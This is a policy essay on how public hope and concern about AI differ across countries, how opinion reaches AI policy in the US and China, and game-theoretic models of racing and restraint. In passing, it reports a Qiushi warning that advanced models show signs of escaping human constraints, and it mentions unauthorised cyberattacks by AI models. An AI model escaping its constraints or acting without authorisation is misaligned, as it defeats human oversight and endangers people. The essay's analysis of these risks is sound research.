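A country's hope about AI and its concern about the dangers can each be high or low, so the table below rates them separately. The concern ratings use GlobeScan's survey of 33 markets. In the median market, 27% of people called the dangers of AI very serious, and countries above that figure count as more concerned. The hope ratings use results from Ipsos, Public First and Pew, and for Indonesia and Thailand, Stanford HAI's finding that Southeast Asians are consistently among the most optimistic.

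| | Less concerned about danger | More concerned about danger |
|---|---|---|
| **More hopeful** | China (13%), Thailand (12%), Vietnam (19%), South Korea (21%) | India (40%), Indonesia (39%) |
| **Less hopeful** | France (18%), Italy (13%) | United States (40%) |

Britain, Canada, Germany, Brazil, Nigeria and Singapore are too close to the median to classify as above or below it. If each country had about 240 Gen Z respondents, the margin of error is between five and six points.

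In the top right cell, the public expects a lot from AI and also takes its dangers seriously. India and Indonesia are therefore the clearest counterexamples to the idea that optimistic publics are indifferent to danger. Publics like these could support a safety agreement as a way to get the benefits of AI while avoiding disaster. In the bottom left cell, people are neither enthusiastic nor especially frightened, and may see little reason to care about AI policy.

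In the two countries that matter most to an ambitious agreement, greater optimism does seem to go with less concern: the Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public, and less worried. The Chinese students' answers about extinction fit this pattern, although Chinese respondents still want AI regulated.

The positions of the less hopeful European countries are much less certain, because GlobeScan's published concern figures cover only young people. About half of Italian adults told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, so Italy would probably move to the right if the figures covered everyone. France might move as well. French adults scored higher than German adults on every comparison of risk described above, but in GlobeScan's data, young Germans are more worried than young French people, by 24% to 18%.

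## Do public attitudes influence what governments do about AI?

Public attitudes influence AI policy mainly when people vote or protest about AI. So far, concerns about electricity bills and water have influenced Americans' votes much more than concerns about dangerous AI. China's leaders are freer to ignore public opinion on AI, although they pay close attention to anything that could cause mass protests.

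### How opinion reaches policy in a democracy

Elections let voters replace politicians they disagree with, and the prospect of losing makes other politicians change their positions. Both effects depend on salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they decide how to vote. A politician can safely ignore a law that 80% of voters want if none of them would change their vote over it, but an issue that would make even 5% of voters switch parties can decide a close race.

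Politicians also influence what voters think. Many people take party cues, adopting the position of the party they already support. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that American voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policies. Party cues probably matter most to people without a firm view, and many people don't have one on AI. Stanford HAI reports that in a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, 41% of Americans worried that federal AI regulation would not go far enough, 27% worried that it would go too far, and about a third weren't sure.

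Organised interests, such as companies, unions and campaign groups, give politicians money and expertise. They follow details of legislation that most voters never hear about, so they tend to have the most influence on issues the public pays little attention to.

Researchers disagree about how strongly policy follows opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) examined 357 substantial changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and slightly less often in foreign affairs. Chance alone would produce a match half the time. Some of the agreement may also come from leaders persuading the public.

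Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy proposals and were more pessimistic. Once they accounted for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. Both sides can accept the study's finding that the American system resists change. Proposals for change that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time.

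The best evidence from foreign affairs concerns war. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) gave Israeli legislators a hypothetical crisis and varied at random whether the public favoured military action. The legislators were more willing to use force when the public supported it. Because public opinion was assigned at random, the experiment shows that it caused the difference, whereas Page and Shapiro could not establish causation. But an agreement on testing AI models would get far less attention than war.

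### American concern and federal inaction

Federal policy on AI has mostly gone against American public opinion. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans, reversing the pattern from before the change of president, so some respondents were probably judging the party in power rather than the government's ability to regulate AI.

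People can doubt that the government can regulate AI well without wanting it to regulate more, but in an October 2026 Reuters poll, most voters wanted new AI rules and thought that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the Republican-led Congress had largely promoted AI and declined to pass restrictions.

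AI played a much larger part in politics in 2026 than in 2023, but Americans were about as pessimistic about it in both years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the share who think AI does more harm than good at 39%, up from 31% in 2025 but almost the same as the 40% in 2023. The level of pessimism therefore can't explain AI's larger role in politics. Salience is a better explanation. Few people had even heard of a data centre two years earlier, according to Levy's *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026).

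### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

Data centres, the computer warehouses that train and run AI, gave Americans something local to vote against. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

The clearest evidence comes from direct votes on data centres. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts 46 measures that limited their development and one that favoured it. Such votes tend to happen where opponents have already organised. In Clarksville, Arkansas, for example, residents collected signatures to force votes on bonds of up to $50 billion and $5 billion for a data centre. The 46 results therefore don't represent the whole country, but in a May survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser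 of the Midterms* (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

It is harder to say whether data centres decided races for Congress. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were not a top issue for most voters. Yet campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them. Candidates often said data centres raised electricity prices, so some people who voted on the economy may have been voting partly on data centres.

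Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were "AI boosters". To tell whether this hurt them, we would need to know the share of boosters among similar Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of Republicans in close races were boosters, 13 or more of 15 losers would be boosters about 40% of the time by chance alone. A count by Data Center Watch, a project of a security consultancy, also lacks a comparison. It found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger rules or restrictions on data centres, ABC News reports. If most of the losers did too, the count wouldn't show that this position helped anyone win.

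A change of position during a campaign is better evidence of influence. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, first opposed any moratorium on data centres, then supported one after his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line. The two parties could expect to gain from that argument only if they thought voters disliked data centres. The Republican was also disagreeing with President Trump, who had said that only communities wanting to be "backwards and poor" should reject data centres.

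Political spending by organised groups was less successful than research on interest groups might suggest. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats for two rival AI camps. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation, while Public First (not the polling company) wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a more sympathetic candidate.

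But election spending is only one form of influence, and companies may have more success once the public stops paying attention and legislators start writing the details of the law.

### What American voters were objecting to

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists voters' concerns as energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Levy describes an alliance of conservative farmers and left-leaning environmentalists who worry about water, pollution and shrinking farmland. These concerns had little to do with losing control of AI. These voters may slow AI development by making it harder to build data centres, but they haven't asked for an agreement with China.

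Voters had little choice between the parties on catastrophic danger from AI. In Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress, where 1 is most sceptical of AI and 5 most favourable, the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Someone who wanted stricter safety rules could look for an individual candidate who agreed, but choosing by party would have made little difference.

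That may change. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) links Democrats' plans for the new Congress to rapid AI progress and unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models. According to AsiaOne, Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would require independent experts to test leading models. Senator Chuck Schumer, whom colleagues expect to lead the Senate, named household energy costs as a priority, which is closer to voters' complaints.

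Trump opposes mandatory AI rules and can veto a bill that imposes them. An override needs two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators can keep a veto in place whatever most voters want. Trump can't run for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than members of Congress do. Ed Mills, a policy analyst quoted by AsiaOne, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. A two-thirds majority is conceivable because the parties are fairly close on safety.

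### Influence without elections in China

Chinese citizens can't vote the Communist Party out, but its leaders have reasons to find out what people want. Officials collect complaints, commission surveys and publish draft rules for comment. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots and similar systems, and the final version that July was noticeably milder. Companies and specialists are the most likely to send detailed comments on such a draft, so the change probably reflects their influence more than the public's.

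Officials' fear of unrest gives ordinary people more influence. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) posted requests for help with welfare benefits on the websites of 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third of the county governments replied. They were considerably more likely to reply if the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials, but not if the writer claimed to be a loyal Party member. Handling welfare requests is very different from deciding national AI policy, but both local officials and national leaders want to avoid protests.

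Unemployment is the AI issue most likely to cause protests in China. Many Chinese workers already expect to lose their jobs to AI, and Truex describes growth in people's own incomes as a particularly important source of support for the regime. The leadership therefore has reason to worry about mass layoffs despite the public's optimism. That worry could lead it to slow automation or compensate workers, but has no obvious connection with a treaty on superintelligence.

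The Chinese government also shapes the opinions it responds to. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors left up a lot of criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act, including posts that supported the government. If the leadership decided to accept limits on AI, the state media that now promote the technology could argue for restraint, and today's public optimism would then be a weak obstacle to those limits.

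### Does public opinion constrain Chinese foreign policy?

Some scholars argue that nationalism limits how far Chinese leaders can compromise abroad, while others think the leaders can stir up or calm nationalism as they please. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss combines the two views. The government chose to allow anti-American protests in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and to prevent them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. But once protesters are on the streets, stopping them is risky, because they may turn on a government that looks weak. Allowing protests can therefore convince a foreign government that China will not back down.

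Experiments suggest that this constraint is real but that governments can get around it. Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) showed Chinese respondents descriptions of territorial disputes. People disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that it never carried out. They also approved more of restraint when the government justified it by promising future success. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2017) found that Chinese leaders could reduce disapproval of backing down by giving certain reasons, such as the economic cost of a conflict.

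Chinese public opinion on Taiwan, perhaps the country's most emotive foreign issue, also leaves the leadership a choice of policies. Truex describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in which about 55% found armed unification acceptable and the same share found the status quo acceptable. In the survey, 31% accepted only aggressive options, 17% accepted only peaceful ones, and the rest accepted a range of policies. Truex thinks an invasion would cause some popular backlash and rejects the idea that Xi Jinping needs one to stay in power.

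The Taiwan survey used an online panel, and some respondents may have exaggerated their support for force. Still, a public that can tolerate several outcomes in Taiwan would probably accept several kinds of AI agreement too. The experiments suggest an exception for agreements that look like giving in to an American threat.

### Official worry in an optimistic country

Official Chinese statements about AI danger became more alarming in November 2026, although the Chinese public remained among the world's most optimistic about AI. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the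 forum LessWrong that month, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

China's economic planning agency said the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. An essay isn't binding, and a promise to legislate faster doesn't specify what the laws will require. The leadership may also have reasons besides fear of AI. Warnings about global danger support China's claim to a leading role in writing international rules, and safety standards can justify more control over companies.

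Whatever the motive for the warnings, widespread public optimism did not prevent them. The leadership might have gone further if the public had been frightened, and evidence from one country can't rule that out.

In the United States, experts and the public differ in nearly the opposite way. Stanford HAI compares 2024 surveys of American adults and of AI experts, most of whom had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

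| Area | Experts expecting a positive effect | Public expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |

American federal policy has been closer to the optimism of experts than to the pessimism of the public. In China, where the public is hopeful about AI, official statements have been closer to the warnings of scientists such as Zeng Yi. In both countries, the views of specialists and leaders therefore seem to be a better guide to policy than polls are. The comparison is loose, because nobody appears to have put the same questions to Chinese experts, and because many American experts who expect AI to improve medicine also worry about losing control of it.

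### Bargaining abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other, and each also has to get the result accepted at home by a legislature, a party, an army or anyone else who can block it. A government's win-set is the set of international deals it could get accepted at home. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

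Suppose two countries are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's largest data centres. Country B will accept up to four inspections. Country A's president would accept any number, but the treaty needs two-thirds of A's senate, and more than a third of senators will reject anything below six because they think fewer inspections would make cheating easy. A's win-set starts at six and B's ends at four, so there is no deal, even though the president and B could have agreed on four.

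Then an AI accident frightens voters in A. The senators still prefer six inspections, but having no treaty now looks worse to them, so they would settle for three. The win-sets overlap at three and four, which means public concern has made agreement possible.

The accident could also have the opposite effect. If voters in A conclude that B can't be trusted with such a dangerous technology, the senators may demand eight inspections, leaving the two sides further apart. Greater concern about AI enlarges a win-set when people fear the technology itself, but can shrink it when they mainly fear the other country.

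A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If A's senators would accept no fewer than four inspections, A's president can truthfully tell B that three won't pass, and B may concede the extra inspection. But the talks may fail if B also has a limit at home.

Domestic politics constrains the American government more than the Chinese one. A formal treaty needs the support of 67 of 100 senators. A president can make many agreements without the Senate, but a successor can usually abandon them. Voters can also punish the president's party in midterm elections, as they did in 2026. China's legislature approves treaties too, but in practice it doesn't reject what the Party leadership wants. Chinese negotiators therefore find it harder to argue that domestic opposition will block a deal, unless they can point to nationalist anger. This gives the Chinese government one reason to allow nationalist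 protests.

American opinion mostly pushes the government towards tighter rules for companies and fewer data centres. Its effect on the prospects for a deal with China is mixed, because many voters support mutual limits on dangerous uses of AI but also want to stay ahead. The president can resist the pressure for rules by vetoing bills, and Congress can't negotiate a treaty on its own. Voters can therefore punish a government for ignoring AI risks more easily than make it seek an agreement.

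Chinese public opinion is a weaker constraint on government, and it mostly concerns jobs, incomes and national pride. A one-sided concession to Washington would hurt the leadership's standing with the public, and public opinion also gives leaders a reason to make sure AI keeps bringing economic benefits. Within those limits, they could probably sign or refuse a safety agreement without much trouble from the public.

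## Does a gap in optimism make an AI race more likely?

A gap in optimism does not by itself make a race more likely. In simple models, two governments race if either thinks disaster is unlikely enough, no matter how much their views differ. They may also race if both are worried but each thinks the other is optimistic.

These models treat a state as a single player with one estimate of the danger, which in practice would be the leadership's. Public optimism matters only if it influences that estimate or a rival's guess about it.

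### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

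A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team has to weigh a better chance of winning against a more dangerous victory. The two balance at

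*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

where *n* is the number of teams and *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. (If the formula gives more than 1, *s* is 1.) With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take every precaution. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

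Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. If the two fully hostile teams in the example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a small lead has to cut corners to keep it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, are more hopeful, because states that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less. In their model, public information is less dangerous than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

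In the 2013 model, every team knows the true chance of disaster, so optimism plays no part. Enmity is the attitude that drives the race, and a country can be very hopeful about AI without minding much who builds it.

### How worried does a state have to be?

Later models ask when the danger would be great enough to make restraint worthwhile. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country can accelerate or proceed at a normal pace. Accelerating improves its chance of arriving first, but imposes a cost *c* on both countries through the added danger. If one country holds back, the other does better by accelerating when

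(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

*A* is the value of arriving first, *B* the value of arriving second, and *x* the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the left side is 2. When *c* is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When *c* is above 2, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to accelerate if the other accelerates. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents this second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma.

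*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, expresses the threshold as a probability. In its model, restraint becomes stable once the perceived chance of disaster exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good victory would be and *D* is how bad disaster would be. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A government could therefore be quite optimistic about AI and still have reason to hold back.

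It may also matter which country is worried, because a country that is behind may need to fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead of the other and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty about the technology is moderate, and the leader would win 73% of the time if both states were equally careful. Under the paper's formulas, the leader would then answer a pause with a pause even if catastrophe were no worse than losing. The laggard, which has more to gain from racing, would do the same only if catastrophe were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

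This is bad news if governments share their publics' views, because China has less computing power than the United States and its people are more hopeful about AI. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls as part of their evidence that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, but those polls are American, and the leader's worry matters least in the example above.

However, a state that pauses in this model can still win, so "pause" is closer to slow and careful development than to stopping. Laggards also behave differently in other models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

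### Two states that disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume both countries see the same danger, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. A small game with invented payoffs illustrates what can happen when beliefs differ. Two states each choose whether to race or show restraint, and *p* is a state's estimate of the chance of disaster if either races.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff | Worried state (*p* = 0.3) | Optimistic state (*p* = 0.1) |
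|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 − 10*p* | 2 | 4 |
| It restrains alone | 0 − 10*p* | −3 | −1 |
| Both race | 2 − 10*p* | −1 | 1 |

If its rival restrains, a state gets 3 by restraining and 5 − 10*p* by racing, so it restrains only if *p* is at least 0.2. If its rival races, racing is better by 2 points whatever *p* is, because the danger exists whether or not the state also races.

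The optimistic state therefore races whatever the other does. The worried state would prefer mutual restraint, but it expects the optimistic state to race, so it races too. By their own estimates, the worried state's payoff is −1 and the optimistic state's is 1.

This race occurs when at least one state puts the chance of disaster below 0.2, however much the two states disagree. States with estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 can both show restraint, even though they disagree far more than states with estimates of 0.15 and 0.1, which race. Convincing the less worried state that the danger is real would do more to make restraint possible than bringing the two states' views closer together.

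### A deal with an optimist

The optimistic state gets 3 from mutual restraint and only 1 from mutual racing, so it has a reason to sign an agreement. But it would get 4 by cheating while the other state kept its word, which tempts it to cheat. A penalty of at least 1 removes that temptation if it is certain to be imposed.

A payment of at least 1 for verified restraint would also work. Paying exactly 1 would leave the worried state with 2 instead of 3, still much better than −1. But it could also get 2 by racing alone and keeping its money, so any larger payment would make it the state with a reason to cheat. A penalty that applies to both states avoids this problem.

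Verification might be enough even without a penalty. Suppose a state that detects cheating starts racing at once, so the cheater gains no lead. The optimist then gets 1 if its cheating is detected and 4 if not, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches one in three.

*The IAEA Solution* offers some formal support for deals that compensate one side for holding back. It models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes reduce the risks without outside enforcement.

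The game assumes that both states do better if both restrain than if both race, even at *p* = 0. An enthusiast might reject this assumption, since someone who expects AI to cure diseases and end poverty may think that any delay is a serious loss. If we add a benefit *b* to every outcome in which at least one state races, the optimistic state gets 1 + *b* from mutual racing. Once *b* is above 2, it prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint and has no reason to sign an agreement whose only incentive is a penalty. Game theorists call the situation deadlock when both states have this preference.

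Optimism can therefore mean a low *p* or a high *b*. A state with a low *p* can still want a treaty with inspections, while a state with a high *b* may need a large payment to join or refuse altogether. Answers to the Ipsos question about benefits and drawbacks don't show which kind of optimism a country has.

### Mistaking a worried rival for an optimist

Now suppose that both states are worried, with *p* at 0.3. Each would restrain if it were sure of the other, but neither can read the other's mind. If *q* is the probability a state gives to its rival restraining, then restraint is the better choice only when

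*q* ≥ 0.2 / *p*

At *p* = 0.3, a state will hold back only if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will too. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is an optimist, who would certainly race, it can be at most 60% confident, so it races. If both states wrongly suspect each other like this, each gets −1 instead of the 3 it would get from the mutual restraint they both prefer.

A state may race even if it knows that its rival is worried about AI. If it believes the rival sees it as an optimist, it will expect the rival to race, and will race as well.

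A more worried state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. It needs 40% confidence at *p* = 0.5 and 25% at *p* = 0.8. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that a country will want to accelerate if it expects its rival to, so they emphasise checks that let each side prove it is holding back.

If surveys exaggerate Chinese optimism, for instance because respondents hide their doubts, an American official who treats them as a guide to Beijing's intentions might give up on an available agreement. Conversely, a Chinese official who inferred from American polls that Washington was eager to slow down would have misjudged an administration that was loosening the rules.

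Nobody seems to have shown that either government judges the other's intentions by polls about consumer products, and both have better sources. Governments can still misread each other. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

### When worry makes a state hurry

In the games above, more worry leads to more restraint. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a race that is already under way. If somebody is going to deploy AGI anyway, each state would suffer the same harm from a disaster whether it led or followed. That harm therefore doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, and each state has a reason to deploy first even when it expects a net loss.

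Tan then lets each state believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. This gives it an extra reason to go first, worth

*D* × (own chance of a safe AI − rival's chance of a safe AI)

where *D* is the cost of a disaster. If a state puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and *D* is 100, the extra reason is worth 10. If *D* is 200, it is worth 20. The state that most fears a disaster therefore has the strongest reason to hurry, which Tan calls the Saviour's Trap.

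The optimism gap could itself make a race more likely. Americans who see from polls that the Chinese public is enthusiastic about AI may conclude that Chinese developers would be careless, and that a safer American AI has to come first. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people in a 2026 Public First poll of 15 countries trusted models from their own country most, which is slight evidence of this attitude. However, people can trust a chatbot without trusting its makers to control a superintelligence.

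A worried state may hold back or rush, depending on what it expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's model, a state that waits loses to its rival, whereas in the worked game, nobody builds the dangerous system if both sides hold back. Worried governments are therefore more likely to seek an agreement if they believe it could hold.

### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that a rival's behaviour may matter more than the level of danger. Participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

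People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would. A separate measure of each person's attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either, but the opponent's last move did. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

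Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. This evidence is weaker, because the effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

Governments have advisers and more time to decide than the 338 people in this analysis. A reckless player in the experiment also endangered only their own winnings, while an AI disaster would harm everyone. Still, the results count against the simple idea that hopeful players race and cautious players don't.

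openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* and the essay in Asterisk both suggest that fear of falling behind may explain some of the optimism in China. If so, that fear could cause both optimism and a willingness to race, without either one causing the other.

### Who do people think is ahead?

If falling behind makes people take risks, it matters whether they think they are behind. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults in late June 2026. Earlier that month, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) described the Public First poll, whose results on American opinion were very different.

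| Americans' view | Pew Research Center | Public First, as reported by Chen |
|---|---|---|
| China is ahead | 36% | 24% |
| The United States is ahead | 12% | 51% |
| About equal | 18% | (not given) |
| Not sure | 33% | (not given) |

Pew let people answer "not sure" or "equally advanced", and half of them did. If Public First pushed people harder to pick a country, that could explain why so many more chose the United States. It can't explain why fewer chose China, since removing the other options could only have raised China's share above 36%. The samples or the wording must also have differed in a way that affected the answers, so it would be unwise to base an argument on either figure.

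Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries, including Canada, Britain and France, put China ahead. The Next Web describes this as a clear majority in each of the 11, but Chen says only that the share was at least 40% in those three, so in some countries this group may have been the largest without being a majority. Public First didn't survey people in China, so its poll doesn't show whether the Chinese public thinks China is behind.

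Wanting to lead is also different from fearing that one is behind. In Pew's survey, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%) but less likely to think China was ahead (30% to 43%). Men and women differed in the same way. In both comparisons, the group more likely to think China was ahead cared less about leading, which we would not expect if fear of falling behind were the main reason people want to win. These comparisons are between groups, though, so individuals could still follow the expected pattern.

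Age made the largest difference. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

### Is optimism a strategic advantage?

Some writers treat Chinese optimism about AI as a strategic advantage. A June 2026 opinion piece in The Washington Times said China was only three to six months behind the American frontier and argued that, with a gap that small, "U.S. hesitation is a strategic advantage for China". David Sacks gave a similar warning in Davos.

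The claim is more plausible for the adoption of AI than for its development. A hospital can install an AI system much more easily if its staff want to use it, and enthusiastic customers will try new products. Training a more advanced model, by contrast, requires chips, electricity, money and a fairly small number of skilled people. *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) describes China as betting on scale and real-world use while the United States pursues breakthroughs. Klaassen and McDonald think China may already be years ahead in deployment, but they credit industrial policy and central coordination, which don't obviously depend on public enthusiasm.

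China may not even lead in adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares several conflicting surveys. In one from July 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. A March 2025 McKinsey survey found AI use about equally widespread in Greater China and North America. If optimism determined adoption, China's 47-point lead in optimism should have produced a clearer advantage.

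The distinction also matters for safety coordination. Using AI to move containers at a Chinese port does little to bring anyone closer to an uncontrollable superintelligence. If China mainly wants to spread existing AI through its economy, a limit on training the most advanced models would hinder it less than the word "race" suggests. Abraham and colleagues mention this possible difference in priorities but leave it out of their model.

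Over several years, public enthusiasm could still support frontier development by increasing adoption. Customers who pay for AI services help fund the training of the next model, and a government that has built its economy around AI may be reluctant to accept any limit on it.

American pessimism may have a more direct effect on frontier development, because local opposition can stop or delay data centres. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this could make a race more dangerous if only the leader slows down. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.8, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25. The model leaves out the benefits of extra time, such as more research on how to control AI, so this result supports both countries slowing down together rather than building data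 centres as fast as possible.

### Money, chips and fear

Optimism about AI is a poor predictor of which countries compete at the frontier. People in India and Indonesia are hopeful about AI, but neither country is among the leading AI powers. American companies lead even though Americans are among the most pessimistic people surveyed.

Money predicts an AI race better than public optimism does. Pearls and Irritations' *America builds AI, China uses it to transform systems* puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times the Chinese figure. Including state funding would narrow that gap, but public opinion clearly didn't stop American investors. China's shortage of advanced chips also limits its frontier models more immediately than any change in public mood would.

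The number of competing firms may also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, so the model can produce a race without optimism.

Fear of the rival seems to be the strongest political motive, at least in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a bipartisan agreement that America must not lose. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". President Trump took the same view in July 2026, saying of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period" (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China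 is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*).

How much there is to fear depends on what the winner would gain. People in Silicon Valley often assume the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. A writer for the Lowy Institute who studies Chinese technology doubts that AI would provide one. In most of these models, restraint is easier when the winner gains less, so persuading governments that winning would not bring such an advantage might help more than changing how their citizens feel about AI.

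China may not be racing hard yet. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the United States and China were not really racing, despite stories that they were. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if that story becomes widely accepted. American officials who describe Chinese optimism as a threat make that reaction more likely, whether or not the optimism is real.

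## Do optimistic and worried countries adopt different AI rules?

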